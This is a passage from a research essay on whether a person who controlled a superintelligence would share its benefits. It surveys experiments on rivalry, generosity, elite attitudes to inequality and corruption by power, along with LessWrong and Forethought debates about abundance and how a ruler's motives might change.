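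These figures can understate or overstate how much people care about rank. Someone who would not give up half their income for a higher rank may still care about rank, just not that much. Someone who chooses the higher rank in income may not care about rank in holidays or safety. Bottan and colleagues found that people wanted their peers to get better grades and drive safer cars, even though they also wanted to look good on both counts themselves. A large minority of people, and perhaps a majority, seem unwilling to give up much to make others poorer.

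### People who are already ahead

Most of this research concerns people who are behind, fear falling behind, or want to bring down somebody richer. The question about a controller is instead whether someone who is far ahead, and certain to stay there, would refuse other people a large gain that required giving up almost nothing.

The closest test comes from a dictator game, in which one person decides how much money they and a stranger will each receive, and the stranger has no say. In ordinary versions, each coin given away costs the giver a coin. *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) cites an analysis of 616 such experiments, in which people gave away an average of 28.3%, most often either nothing or half. That seems encouraging, since someone who controlled a superintelligence could help others while giving up far less. But Celse notes that this generosity can disappear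 when the rules also let people take the stranger's money, which the controller of a superintelligence could do too.

In *Pareto Damaging Behaviors*, Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2005) designed a dictator game in which giving to a stranger often cost nothing. Suppose you can keep up to 80 tokens if the stranger gets no more than 30, or up to 40 if the stranger gets as many as 90. If you keep 80, you can give the stranger anything from 0 to 30 without changing your own payment. At Berkeley, 58 people each made 50 such decisions with different numbers, and each token was worth a third of a dollar.

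The researchers excluded five people who often made choices that left both sides poorer than necessary, perhaps because they were confused. Of the other 53 people, 26 kept as much as they could and gave the stranger everything that cost them nothing, in all or nearly all of their decisions. Another seven also gave the stranger whatever cost them nothing, and sometimes sacrificed their own money when the stranger would gain much more. Only three consistently kept the most they could and gave the stranger nothing. Seven others kept the most they could but gave the stranger what looked like a random share of the free money, as though they did not care how much the stranger got. The remaining ten mostly mixed self-interest with a dislike of inequality, and sometimes threw away their own tokens to narrow the gap.

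Of the 53 people in the experiment, 33 reliably gave when giving was free, and three reliably refused. Fifteen of the 26 givers who looked after themselves first faced choices in which the free gift would leave the stranger with more than they had, and none of them stopped at an equal split. If we picked a controller at random from people like these, there would be about a one in eighteen chance of getting someone who would refuse a free gift out of rivalry. With so few people in the experiment, the true chance could plausibly be as low as 1% or as high as 16%. The seven who didn't seem to care are a separate worry, because an indifferent controller might help everyone, help a few people, or never get round to it.

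The results are less reassuring when counted by decision instead of by person. Subjects withheld at least part of a free gain from the stranger in about a fifth of the decisions that the researchers analysed, and 83% of those choices made the outcome more unequal.

People also sometimes reject gains for others for reasons unrelated to their own rank. *The Behavioral Tradeoff between Efficiency and Equity when a Majority Rules* describes experiments in which some voters could support a policy that made others better off without making themselves better or worse off. Nearly half of these voters opposed it because they preferred a more equal distribution, although the same policy won wide support when a fair random draw played a part. A controller with this attitude might object to a gift that favoured some countries over others, but would have no reason to refuse one that benefited everyone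 equally.

People may also dislike changes in who ranks above whom. In *Rank reversal aversion inhibits redistribution across societies*, by Xie, Ho and colleagues, people decided whether to move money from a richer person to a poorer one. Adults were twice as likely to reject a transfer if it would make the poorer person the richer of the two. The first experiments used subjects from India, America and China, according to Quartz's *Humans want equality, researchers found*, and the aversion was exceptionally strong among nomadic Tibetan herders. Children developed the aversion between the ages of six and seven, about two years after they began to object to inequality. *Self-interest overrides rank-reversal aversion in resource distribution* reports a small experiment with 55 people in which the aversion also appeared when the participants' own rank was at stake, but self-interest could outweigh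 it.

This aversion would not stop a controller from making the nearly free gift, because the giver would stay in first place. It could matter if the controller wanted to preserve the order among everyone else. A programme that lifted the poorest people above the middle class would change that order, though an equal gift to everyone would preserve it.

In these dictator games, no one's lead was worth more than about $35 or lasted beyond the session. The games also tested only whether people would share money. An experiment closer to the control of superintelligence would make one participant enormously richer than the rest, let that person multiply everyone else's earnings for a penny, and then ask that person whether the others could vote on what happened next.

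## Whether the rich and powerful are more rivalrous than others

Whoever ends up controlling a superintelligence will probably have competed for years for money, office or the leadership of a company, and will then have more power than anyone before them. Either fact could mean they are more rivalrous than the students in the money-burning experiments. Ruthless people may be more likely to reach the top (selection), or power may change whoever holds it (corruption). Choosing a better person would solve the problem if selection were the only cause, but if power corrupts nearly everyone, the choice of person matters much less than the limits on what that person can do.

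Most research on the rich and powerful measures something close to rivalry, not rivalry itself. People can be selfish, or think large inequalities are fair, without wanting anyone else to be poorer.

### Whether the rich are less kind

Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop reviewed the research in *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior* (2021) and found that, in most newer studies, people of higher status were, if anything, more helpful. Earlier studies had seemed to show that wealth makes people less considerate. Paul Piff and his colleagues, for example, reported in 2012 that people of higher social class behave more unethically, and one proposed explanation was that rich people feel less empathy. By the time of the 2021 review, two attempts to repeat one of the early studies had failed.

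The newer studies had problems too. Many relied on what people said about their own generosity, and rich people may feel more pressure to look generous. In experiments with money, a rich person may also give more because ten euros matter less to them. Andreoni and his co-authors wanted to test people without their knowing it, so they delivered letters to the wrong houses in a Dutch city. They chose 180 rich households, with an average wealth of about €2.5 million, and 180 poor ones, with an average of about €27,000. People could see through the envelope that it held a postcard from a grandfather to his grandson and either a banknote or a bank-transfer card that only the grandson could cash.

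Rich households returned 81% of the letters and poor households 38%. For letters with transfer cards, the rates were 86% and 48%. Those letters more closely resemble a gift that a controller could make with almost no sacrifice, because the card was worthless to whoever found it and posting the letter took about three minutes.

Part of the difference came from the strain of being poor. Poor households returned fewer letters the longer it had been since payday, while rich households showed no such pattern. Once the researchers allowed for this and for the distance to the nearest postbox, the gap for transfer cards shrank from 38 percentage points to 31. An earlier version of the paper, *Are the Rich More Selfish than the Poor*, found no difference in social preferences after accounting for the pressures of poverty and for how much the money was worth to each household. I would therefore conclude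 only that the rich were no less kind, not that they were kinder.

Forwarding a letter is also an easy kindness for a rivalrous person, because a boy's small windfall threatens nobody's rank. How much a person has to spare matters too. PsyPost's *People with higher socioeconomic status are more charitable with their money* (2022) describes a study in which people of higher status gave more money than others but less of their time, so they were generous with what they had plenty of. A controller would have plenty of money, and machines to do the work of giving it away.

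### How elites judge inequality

The three researchers who designed the free-gift game at Berkeley later worked with the economist Pamela Jakiela on *The Distributional Preferences of an Elite*. They tested 208 Yale Law School students in 2007, 2010 and 2013, according to Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession's *Economic Inequality*, and compared them with other Americans. Each subject repeatedly divided money with a stranger as the price of giving changed. As two of the researchers explained in Slate (2015), a selfish person keeps everything at any price, while a fair-minded person keeps and gives about the same amount on average. Someone who cares about the combined total gives a lot when giving is cheap and little when it is expensive.

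The Yale students put more weight on their own payoff than the general public did. According to Boston University, they also favoured a larger total over an equal split by four to one. Berkeley undergraduates did so by about three to two, and American adults were evenly divided.

The finding about selfishness has not held up well. The Yale students had played an interactive version of the game, while the general public had played a standard dictator game. *Are elites really less fair-minded?* gave everyone the standard version and found no significant class differences, and any differences ran the other way.

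Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2025), in *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?*, avoided the problem by having their subjects divide other people's money. In each pair of workers, one had won $6 and the other nothing, either by a coin toss or by doing more of a task. The researchers asked 271 MBA students at Cornell how much to move from the winner to the loser. When a coin toss had picked the winner, the students' choices were on average about as unequal as a split of $4.30 for the winner and $1.70 for the loser. The choices of ordinary Americans in four other studies were closer to $3.90 and $2.10. When the winner had done more work, the two groups hardly differed.

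As a group, the students did not act as if winners should take all. About 23% fitted the researchers' definition of a libertarian, someone who accepts the inequality however it came about, a smaller share than in the general public. Many of the others moved money to the losers of a coin toss but let the lucky winner stay somewhat ahead.

The students differed more sharply from the public when helping the loser was wasteful. If each dollar taken from the winner gave the loser only 50 cents, the students redistributed much less, whereas ordinary Americans barely react to such a loss. The students' preference could help a controller's beneficiaries if the controller shared it. A controller who cared about the total benefit would have strong reason to share a cure for a disease or the design of a cheap power plant, which can be copied for almost nothing, but less reason to hand over land or computing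 power, which one party gains only if another gives it up.

Wealth itself may not be what makes people comfortable with inequality. *Wealthy Americans and redistribution* (Cohn, Jessen and colleagues, 2023) compared Americans in the top 5% by income or wealth with the other 95%. The rich were more willing to accept inequality, especially those who said they had risen into wealth, but heirs had much the same views as the general public. If being rich changed people's sense of fairness, it should have changed the heirs' too. The self-made may have thought this way before they rose, or the climb may have persuaded them that people get what they earn. A founder who grew rich from AI would be among the self-made.

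The top 5% includes many doctors and lawyers, who live very differently from billionaires. Both groups of researchers also had people divide money between strangers, so the results cannot show whether the rich want to stay ahead themselves.

### What happens when chance hands out power

Scandals among real leaders can't show that power corrupts, because a corrupt minister may have been corrupt before taking office. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning power at random. In their first experiment, 162 students at a Swiss business school each decided how much they and their followers would earn, and the followers had no say. A typical leader started with 220 points and a follower with 190. The leader could leave these amounts unchanged, give up 10 points to raise the follower's pay by 20, or gain 50 points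 by lowering the follower's pay by 60.

The researchers increased some leaders' power by giving them three followers instead of one. They also gave some leaders a fourth option, which earned the leader 150 extra points and reduced the followers' total by 180. Among leaders with one follower and no fourth option, 39% enriched themselves at the group's expense. The figure was about 60% for leaders with either three followers or the fourth option, and 78% for those with both.

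In the second experiment, the researchers first asked everyone what a responsible leader would do. About 3% chose the option that enriched the leader and left the group poorer. Then 168 of the students became leaders and made 15 decisions each, and some gained followers and options along the way. Among leaders who had not endorsed that option beforehand, 81% of those who gained power took it at least once in the last ten rounds, compared with 53% of those whose power stayed the same.

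Students who scored high on honesty behaved better at the start, but extra power worsened their behaviour about as much as anyone else's. Power had its largest effect on leaders with high testosterone. In *Testosterone increases narcissism and corruption among those with power, study suggests*, Dolan (2018) reports on later research that linked the hormone to a sense of entitlement and a willingness to exploit others. If that is right, selection and corruption compound each other, because some of the people most likely to seek power may also be the ones it changes most.

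The evidence that power alone did the damage is weaker. In the second experiment, giving leaders more followers raised the estimated probability that a leader would take the selfish option in all five rounds of a stage only from 20% to 25%, a difference that may be due to chance. The probability reached 39% after leaders got the fourth option, which tripled what they could gain. Some of what looks like corruption by power may therefore be temptation by a larger sum, and a controller who already owned almost everything would feel little of that temptation.

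Other features of the design do resemble the position of someone who controlled superintelligence. A leader with one follower took 60 points from that person, but a leader with three took 20 from each, and Bendahan and his co-authors acknowledge that this may have made the harm feel smaller. A controller could spread a harm over eight billion people. The leaders also ran no risk of discovery or punishment, so they were more like secure rulers than ordinary managers are.

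The leaders were about 21 years old, and those in the second experiment took home $59 on average. Larger stakes might make people more careful or more ruthless. The leaders held power for only one session, which cannot show what decades in power do to someone. The lives of historical rulers are better evidence of that. The leaders also could not make their followers poorer without enriching themselves, so the experiments do not test whether power over others' pay makes people more spiteful. They are good evidence that it makes people more selfish, at least briefly.

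### Narcissism, psychopathy and sadism

Some people have little goodwill even before they gain power. Psychologists call four relevant traits the "dark tetrad". Narcissists overestimate their own importance and feel entitled to special treatment, Machiavellians manipulate people for their own ends, psychopaths lack empathy and guilt, and sadists enjoy others' suffering. *What is malevolence?*, an essay on how common such traits are, defines malevolence as a tendency to disvalue, or fail to value, other people's well-being.

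That definition covers people who would respond quite differently to a chance to give to others at almost no loss to themselves. A sadist might accept a loss to prevent the gift, a psychopath might give or refuse on a whim, and a narcissist might give in order to be admired. The essay describes "communal narcissists", who see themselves as exceptionally caring and want admiration for it. A ruler of this kind might share wealth but not power.

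David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argue for worrying about such leaders in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*. They say that Hitler, Stalin and Mao, who presided over some of the worst atrocities in history, all showed strong dark traits. People with these traits often crave power, and charm or ruthlessness may help them get it. Advanced AI could then make their rule permanent and leave nobody able to restrain them.

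Althaus and Baumann say only that people with dark traits "might even be overrepresented" among business, military and political leaders. They also grant that political instability or extremist ideas may explain the dictators' atrocities better than personality does, though they think personality matters a great deal in autocracies. They name more benevolent autocrats, such as Marcus Aurelius and Lee Kuan Yew, as counterexamples.

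Callous people tend to be impulsive, which is a handicap in a long career. The most dangerous people would be the exceptions, who are cruel and grandiose but patient. They seldom see a therapist or go to prison, so doctors and courts rarely identify them, and they can lie on a questionnaire. Althaus and Baumann therefore want researchers to develop character tests that nobody can fake, for use on candidates for the most powerful positions. They warn, however, that a government could use such tests to brand its opponents psychopaths.

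Stalin repeatedly risked prison and death for communism before he came to power, and *What is malevolence?* takes this as a sign that a person can have both dark traits and a sincere wish to improve the world. So a founder's sincere belief in a better future for everyone is weaker evidence of good character than it seems.

### How many people could be trusted

In an exchange on LessWrong, Seth Herd guessed that about 99% of humanity, and about 95% of the people in control of AGI projects, have more empathy than sadism. Another commenter took him to mean that roughly 89–98% of people could be trusted with a superintelligence, and was bewildered. The commenter estimated that very roughly 6% of people are narcissistic, 4% are sadistic and between 1% and 10% are psychopathic. Allowing for overlap, about one person in ten would have at least one of these traits.

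The figure for narcissism is possible but high compared with the one in *What is malevolence?*, which estimates that at least 2% or so of the population meet the criteria for narcissistic personality disorder, and at least 2% meet those for psychopathy. These traits vary by degree, so all such numbers depend on where psychologists set the cut-offs, which are fairly arbitrary.

The share of people who count as sadistic depends heavily on where the line is drawn. In one survey of more than 37,000 people, over 16% agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant suffering themselves. That is four times the commenter's figure. But someone who agreed may have been thinking only of an abusive former partner, and may wish nearly everyone else well. On a website where people can measure their own dark traits, about 3% gave sets of answers that the essay describes as concerning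 in someone with influence over transformative AI. Visitors to such a site are not a random sample, and some may exaggerate for fun.

Even if the commenter's figures are right, they don't directly refute Herd's guess, because many narcissists may wish others more good than harm. The two also disagree about much more than the prevalence of dark traits. The commenter thinks that over half of all people have such traits or would become corrupt with that much power, and that more than half of the rest would cause a catastrophe by mistake, despite good intentions. This leaves fewer than a quarter who could be trusted. Dark traits account for only about ten percentage points of the gap between this estimate and Herd's, and corruption and error account for nearly all the rest.

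Bendahan's experiments partly support the commenter on corruption, since most of the leaders with extra power broke their own standard. But they did so for money, which would hardly tempt someone who controlled superintelligence. Herd expects many people in that position to enjoy being hailed as the hero who brought in a golden age. The commenter replies that a ruler who craved adoration could rewire people's brains to supply it, or create suffering people to rescue them.

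### Why the tail matters more than the average

On average, rich people seem about as kind as others and somewhat more at ease with inequality. Knowing these averages would be enough if a thousand rich people made the decision together, but if one person decides for everyone, the proportion of people with extreme traits matters more. Selection can change that proportion a great deal while hardly moving the average.

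The commenter guesses that the odds of having psychopathic or narcissistic traits are about five times as high among people who will end up running AGI projects as in the general population. That would mean about 36% of these leaders have such traits if 10% of the general population does, or about 9% if 2% does. Herd agrees that the rise of sociopathic people is "the big concern", but he doubts that powerful people tend to be more sadistic and hopes that the opposite is true, except in dictatorships.

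A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on who is right. Suppose that a dark trait and whatever carries people to the top both follow bell curves. Suppose also that we worry about the 2.3% of people highest in the trait, and that a controller comes from the highest one in a million on the other curve. If the two are unrelated, the chance that the controller is in the worrying group is 2.3%. With a correlation of 0.1, which most of the studies described here would be too small to detect, the chance is about 6.5%. It rises to about 30% with a correlation of 0.3 and falls to 0.6% with a correlation of −0.1.

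Real careers also depend on luck, family and timing, which would bring all these figures closer to 2.3%. The route to power could matter as much. A company that needs the trust of investors and the loyalty of talented staff may weed out some cruel people who would do well in a violent struggle for control of a state.

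## Whether abundance would make sharing easy

Scott Alexander wrote *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* in January 2026 for well-off people in Silicon Valley who feared joining a permanent underclass. People in this underclass could never rise, because AI would have replaced human work and the distribution of wealth would stay as it was. Alexander later decided he had got the tone wrong and restated the argument more plainly in *Open Thread 415*.

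Alexander reasons that if AI proves less dramatic than people expect, human work will still be worth something. If it is dramatic, the economy might grow a hundredfold, as in the Industrial Revolution, or a millionfold, as people settle the solar system. Anyone whose savings grew with the economy would then be safe, since $25,000 in shares today would be worth $2.5 million after hundredfold growth. People with no savings would need the small transfers described at the start to stay as well off as they are now: 1% of all wealth after hundredfold growth, or 0.0001% after millionfold growth. Americans already redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government, and many people who are getting rich from AI say they want to give. He therefore expects the poor to get their 1%.

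He thinks a few oligarchs would capture everything in only a narrow range of futures, and that even then one generous oligarch would be enough. The joke about owning a moon comes from a pledge by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, to give away 10% of his wealth.

The figure of 1% is somewhat high. After hundredfold growth, 1% of the economy would equal the whole economy today, so if people without savings now live on half of all income, 0.5% would maintain their current income. But the figure applies only after the growth has happened. Alexander concedes that before then, people whose industries AI disrupts early may have a very bad time, that there may be a great many of them, and that their savings could run out.

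### What rich people give now

Alexander compares a share of wealth with shares of income, but this matters little, because giving away 1% of a fortune once is worth about as much as giving away 1% of the income from it every year. A bigger problem is that his 2% is an average for a whole country, whereas a controller would be one person, probably a very rich one.

Billionaires as a group could give away far more than they do without becoming poorer. *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025) puts their total wealth at about $16 trillion. At a 5% return, that would earn them $800 billion a year, and they give away around $50 billion, or 6% of it. Fortune (2025) reports that billionaires gave or pledged about $185 billion over a decade, or 3.25% of their wealth. Both sets of figures work out to about 0.3% of wealth a year.

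Individuals vary widely, though. A third of the 400 richest Americans had given away less than 1% of their fortunes, while ten had given at least 20%, according to ThinkAdvisor's *10 Most Generous American Billionaires* (2024). A Forbes article republished by Graphic Online reports that 74% of the list had given less than 5%. That was the highest share since Forbes began scoring their giving in 2020, because fortunes had grown faster than gifts. Elon Musk and Larry Page, who together have more than $1 trillion, are not among the 25 largest lifetime donors, ProPakistani (2026) reports. If one of the 400 gained control of a superintelligence and stayed as generous, there would be about a one in three chance that the world got less than 1%.

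After millionfold growth, the share of their wealth that people would need to give is so small that stinginess of this kind hardly matters. For someone with $200 billion, 1% is $2 billion, but 0.0001% is $200,000.

Lifetime totals may also understate what people will eventually give, since many plan to give late in life or in their wills. Under the Giving Pledge, which Warren Buffett, Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates started in 2010, billionaires promise to give away at least half their wealth by the time they die. Fortune counts 256 signers, nine of whom have fulfilled the pledge. The original 57 American signers have become 166% richer, after inflation. A controller whose AI had cured ageing would not have even the deadline that death sets for these signers.

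The gifts also have to reach the people who need them. Of the $617 billion that Americans gave in 2025, $152 billion went to religion, $99.5 billion to human services and $33 billion to international affairs, according to Giving USA's *Charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025*. Human services and international affairs together received about 21% of the total, so if charity is 2% of income, they get roughly 0.4%, and international affairs alone gets 0.1%. Some of the money for churches, schools and hospitals helps poor people too, but most of Alexander's 2% does not go to relieving poverty, and very little of it leaves the country. A controller with the same habits might look after poor Americans and do much less for poor Nigerians.

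Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long said that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) that abundance does not lead to sharing unless the holder wants to share. The Earth takes up about 0.000000045% of the sky as seen from the Sun, so an AI collecting all the Sun's energy could leave us our sunlight by giving up that fraction of it. But the same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and Arnault will not send you $77 just because he can afford it.

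Yudkowsky is writing about AI that cares nothing for people, and he says he isn't accusing Arnault of never doing any good. Most human controllers would care about someone. His point still applies to them in a weaker form, because a charitable person has countless causes to choose from. Arnault would run out of money before he had spent $77 on three billion different things. So even a generous controller would share with ordinary people only if they were among the things the controller wanted to spend money on.

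### Giving to people who have nothing to offer

The 25% that passes through government is even weaker evidence of generosity. Taxpayers have to pay it, and the politicians who set the rate need votes from the people who benefit. Someone who controlled obedient AI might not need those people's work or votes. Only the 2% is given voluntarily, and some of that is given for a tax deduction or a better reputation.

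Governments already support many people they have no use for, including prisoners and people who will never be able to work. Voters may insist on this because they might one day need such help or have relatives who do, but many also support help for people quite unlike themselves. That sympathy would not vanish when machines took over the work. But voters could no longer insist on the help, so it would depend on the controller's sympathy.

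Alexander's argument doesn't require the controller to become more generous as the economy grows. If the controller gives away 1% now, giving away 1% after hundredfold growth would be enough. This matters because there is little sign that wealth raises the share people give. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* notes that billionaires give barely a larger fraction of their wealth than the middle class, despite being thousands of times richer. That gives little reason to hope that abundance will turn selfish people into philanthropists, but everyone could still be fed without such a change.

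### Land, attention and rank

"As well off as today" is an easy standard to meet for food, medicine and machines, because a larger economy can supply more of them, but it is harder to meet for land. Suppose that a fifth of what people spend today pays for land, and that rich buyers bid up its price in proportion to the size of the economy while everything else costs the same as now. After hundredfold growth, today's way of life would cost 0.8 + 0.2 × 100 = 20.8 times as much. If everyone except a few owners depended on redistribution, they would need about 21% of total wealth to live as they do now, instead of the 1% they would need if land prices had not risen. After millionfold growth they would still need about 20%.

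These numbers are invented, and they describe a bad case. People could manage with less land, or accept some of it on a moon. Prices also rise only if somebody else wants to buy, and a controller who has a galaxy may not want housing on Earth. But the example shows that growth can shrink the necessary share towards zero only for things that growth produces.

Human attention is also limited. AI could give every child a superb tutor, but a grandmother would still have limited time for her grandchildren. Politicians and the public can listen to only so many people, so someone who kept today's income while others became a hundred times richer would find it much harder to be heard.

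Rank is the extreme case. People who held $25,000 in shares would keep their rank, but someone with an average income today who then lived on the redistributed 1% would have a hundredth of the average. Luttmer found that people's happiness fell with each doubling of local earnings. A hundredfold rise is between six and seven doublings, so if the effect held that far, the loss would be about 0.9 points on his seven-point scale. It may not hold, because the person's neighbours would probably be living on the same 1%.

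Alexander concedes that it might be irritating to have a neighbour who was permanently richer and owned "a 20% bigger moon", but he says money is only one kind of status. Jeff Bezos, Malala Yousafzai and Dolly Parton all have high status for different reasons. He urges his readers to seek the kind that comes from having helped at a decisive moment in history. This is good advice for people with the talent and opportunity to follow it, but most others will just be outranked in several ways.

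### The urge to lord it over others

cousin_it agrees that powerful people have at least a little charity in them, but charity is not their only small urge. They also like to lord it over others. For now they need other people as workers and soldiers. Once they don't, he argues, there will be more profitable uses for the world's output than a comfortable retirement for everyone else, and the powerless will have only charity to rely on. He expects a huge gap in power to produce more mistreatment than charity. Some people might end up in pleasant places under a kind owner, and many more under someone less kind.

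This objection applies Alexander's arithmetic to harm. If 1% of a vast fortune is enough to feed everyone, it is also enough to watch, punish and humiliate them. Growth makes both kindness and cruelty affordable, so we can't predict from the size of the fortune which one a ruler will choose. That depends on whether the ruler wishes people more good than harm, as in the example of the nearly free gift. A ruler could also choose both, feeding people well while forcing them to submit.

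In Seth Herd and cousin_it's debate, *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one...* (2026), cousin_it argues that Leopold II treated Belgians well and the Congolese horribly because he had more power over the Congolese. Herd answers in a longer essay, *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026), that Leopold wanted rubber, and that a ruler with a superintelligence would not have to rob anyone to get rich. Leopold's case alone cannot settle the matter, because he had more power over the Congolese, had more to gain from hurting them, and shared the racism of his time.

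Herd's own example is Russian serfdom, which he says he knows about only from asking AI models. He thinks the nobles were selfish but seldom sadistic. Lighter taxes and less forced labour would have reduced their comfort relatively little, but they valued their serfs' welfare too little to give up even that. A critic who commented on the essay was not reassured. Ordinary evil, in the critic's view, is hurting people for a small profit or a bit of fun. Herd replies that profit would no longer be a motive once the ruler's AI could outproduce everyone else. But the fun would remain, and cousin_it is worried about exactly that pleasure in being obeyed.

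### New favourites

cousin_it asks why a kind ruler with plenty of land and energy to spare for favourite creatures would choose us. The ruler could design new creatures without our faults, or keep the people he likes and discard the rest, and nobody could appeal. cousin_it points out that Native Americans fared badly in the early United States, which did not need them. Herd's explanation is that settlers wanted their land, whereas a ruler with whole galaxies would not want ours.

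The objection is serious because it applies even to some very altruistic people. Someone who wanted to create as much happiness as possible might notice that a specially designed mind could be happier than a human being and use less energy. Any energy spent on humans would then be taken from happier minds. Such a person could give away 99% of a fortune without giving any of it to existing people.

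Keeping everyone alive would take very little energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so Yudkowsky calculates that humanity needs about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A ruler would need only a slight attachment to existing people to provide that. Most people are attached to their family, their old friends or their country, and do not usually want to swap them for better ones. But the ruler's attachments might not extend to everyone, and a ruler seems more likely to select a few million favourites from among the living than to replace the whole species.

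### Scraps of an enormous fortune

Herd says that if growth had limits, he would agree with cousin_it that leaders would take most of the wealth and leave scraps for everyone else. But he expects a superintelligence to bring such abundance that the scraps become "arbitrarily huge", and even 1% would give people more material comfort than anyone has ever had. He also says that few people give nothing to strangers, and he doubts that one person could enjoy many galaxies alone.

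cousin_it doubts that the abundance would last if rival rulers spent it on competing with one another. He also thinks that history sets an upper limit on how good people are by nature, and that the limit is low. If people were as kind as Herd believes, there would not be so much easily preventable homelessness.

Homelessness is weaker evidence that people are unwilling to share than it seems. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* discusses things that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries. Each person might be glad to pay a share if everyone else did, but would prefer that the others pay for everything. The economist Milton Friedman described this problem in 1962. Because of it, a society can fail to relieve poverty even though most of its members would pay something to end it. A sole ruler could not wait for others to pay,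 and could end homelessness by giving an order.

But the ruler could not get anyone to match the gift either, and Forethought's example shows how much that can matter. Ten billion people have $100 trillion between them, and there are three things to buy. Basic comforts lose their value quickly as a person gets more of them. Simulated copies of oneself are an unbounded want, each copy being worth as much as the last. Flourishing civilisations are something that everybody values, also without limit, but each person values a dollar spent on them five billion times less than a dollar spent on copies. With x, y and g for the dollars spent on the three goods, the figures in the example correspond to a satisfaction of

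√x + 0.025y + 0.000000000005g

A sole owner of the $100 trillion would spend $400 on comforts, after which another dollar would add more if spent on copies. The owner would spend the rest on copies and nothing on anyone else. If the ten billion people had $10,000 each and decided separately, they would do the same on a smaller scale. But if they could bind one another to contribute, each person's extra dollar would bring in ten billion dollars for the shared good, so they would each spend $100 on comforts and $9,900 on flourishing civilisations.

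### A use for every galaxy

The lonely owner in this example gives nothing at any level of wealth, which is the worst case for Alexander's argument. Forethought lists several desires that could make someone behave this way. Someone might think 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, collect galaxies, build ever more shrines to themselves, or try to own more galaxy-sized works of art than a rival. Herd asks how many galaxies one person can enjoy, but a person who wants to turn them all into something would have a use for every one.

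However, the zero depends on the odd assumption that the owner in the example cares as much about the last dollar spent on others as about the first. People moved by others' hunger or illness usually care most about the first dollars, which relieve the worst suffering, and much less about making comfortable people more comfortable.

Suppose all of today's wealth is one unit, and a ruler divides a much larger economy between a private project and everyone else. The ruler values every unit spent on the project equally, and values each doubling of other people's wealth as much as ten of those units. The ruler's best choice is then to leave others about 14 units (10 ÷ ln 2) and spend the rest on the project. This amount stays the same however rich the ruler becomes. It is 14% of an economy that has grown a hundredfold and 0.0014% of one that has grown a millionfold. In both cases, everyone else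 has about fourteen times as much as the whole world has today.

A ruler who cared less about other people, and valued a doubling of their wealth only as much as a tenth of a unit, would leave them with about a seventh of today's wealth. Further growth would not help them, because the ruler would spend all of it on a bigger project.

So a ruler's gifts depend on how quickly each of the ruler's wants levels off:

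| The ruler's wants | What others get as the economy grows |
|---|---|
| The private project and others' good both matter without limit, the project more | Nothing |
| The project matters without limit, but others' good matters less once they are comfortable | A fixed amount, so a shrinking share |
| The ruler divides spending in fixed proportions | A fixed share, so a growing amount |
| Private wants level off, but others' good matters without limit | Nearly everything, in the end |

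Forethought thinks that fixed proportions describe people's present behaviour quite well. When donors learn that a charity does far more good per dollar than they thought, they rarely give a much larger share of their income. They act as if their budget were split in fixed shares between selfish and generous aims. A ruler who behaved this way and gave away 2% before gaining control would still give away 2% afterwards, and Alexander's argument would succeed.

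Nobody knows how common unbounded wants are. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* finds it somewhat plausible that most people today have wants that level off and care little about distant galaxies. It also allows that future people might want more resources once they have satisfied their other wants or technology gives them new ways to enjoy enormous wealth. Yudkowsky points out that an easygoing friend who shows no wish to rule the universe has never had the chance to. The people who fight their way to control of a superintelligence are also unlikely to be the most easygoing.

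A ruler with unbounded wants might also give for a stranger reason. If the universe is large enough, it may contain many rulers who reason in much the same way, and each could treat his own choice as evidence of what the others will choose. A ruler who used his resources to make copies of himself would expect the others to make copies of themselves, which he does not care about. If he used them for something they all valued, he could expect the others to do the same, producing a great deal of it. Forethought calls this a strong mechanism for generosity, but its researchers disagree about how strong, and it works only on rulers who accept this way of making decisions. The things these rulers all value might also have little to do with the welfare of people on Earth.

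### Being fed, being free and having a say

All of this arithmetic is about providing for people materially, which includes food, housing, medicine and perhaps even a moon. Growth makes it cheaper to provide for people, and a ruler would probably do so unless they were hostile, very cold or committed to the wrong kind of boundless project.

Letting people worship, marry and speak as they like uses hardly any resources. Rulers who forbid it usually do so out of conviction, fear or a desire to be obeyed, and a richer ruler may feel these just as strongly. cousin_it imagines a ruler who sincerely wants to do good and puts gay people through conversion therapy. Abundance could help in one respect, because a ruler with many worlds could let people who disagreed live far apart, though the ruler would still have to be willing to let them go.

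Growth does not reduce the power a ruler gives up by letting people have a say. Herd doubts that people would much miss having one. He writes that they like to feel they have a say, but that even in a democracy they have very little and don't feel that they do. This is true of a single voter, whose ballot almost never decides anything. But millions of voters together can dismiss a government, which is part of why governments redistribute 25% of income. Without that power, people could have a very high income and lose half of it for criticising the ruler.

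Alexander does not claim that a moon would make up for this. He advises readers who fear an oligarchy to fight it rather than start a business software company in the hope of joining it.

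## What unchallenged power would do to a ruler's motives

Until now, every ruler has faced aging, death and enemies who might overthrow them. Someone who controlled the only superintelligence might escape all three. In a 2026 debate on LessWrong, Seth Herd expects this safety to bring out goodwill that fear and rivalry used to suppress, while cousin_it expects the ruler to treat people worse once nobody can object.

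### Herd's argument that secure power "purifies"

Herd accepts that power and cruelty have gone together in the past, but he blames the struggle for power more than holding it. A king who lost his throne might see his family tortured and killed, so he had good reason to strike first. He also relied on courtiers who were afraid to bring him bad news. A superintelligence could keep a ruler safe and answer any question truthfully.

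Herd's argument has five premises, any of which could be false while the others were true.

1. Most people have positive net regard, meaning that they wish others more good than harm.
2. Circumstances largely determine how people behave and, over time, what sort of people they become.
3. Secure power with an obedient superintelligence is the safest position anyone has ever been in.
4. The ruler would go on reflecting for decades or centuries, with honest advice from the AI and criticism from other people.
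5. Reflection of that kind would lead a person with some goodwill to treat others better.

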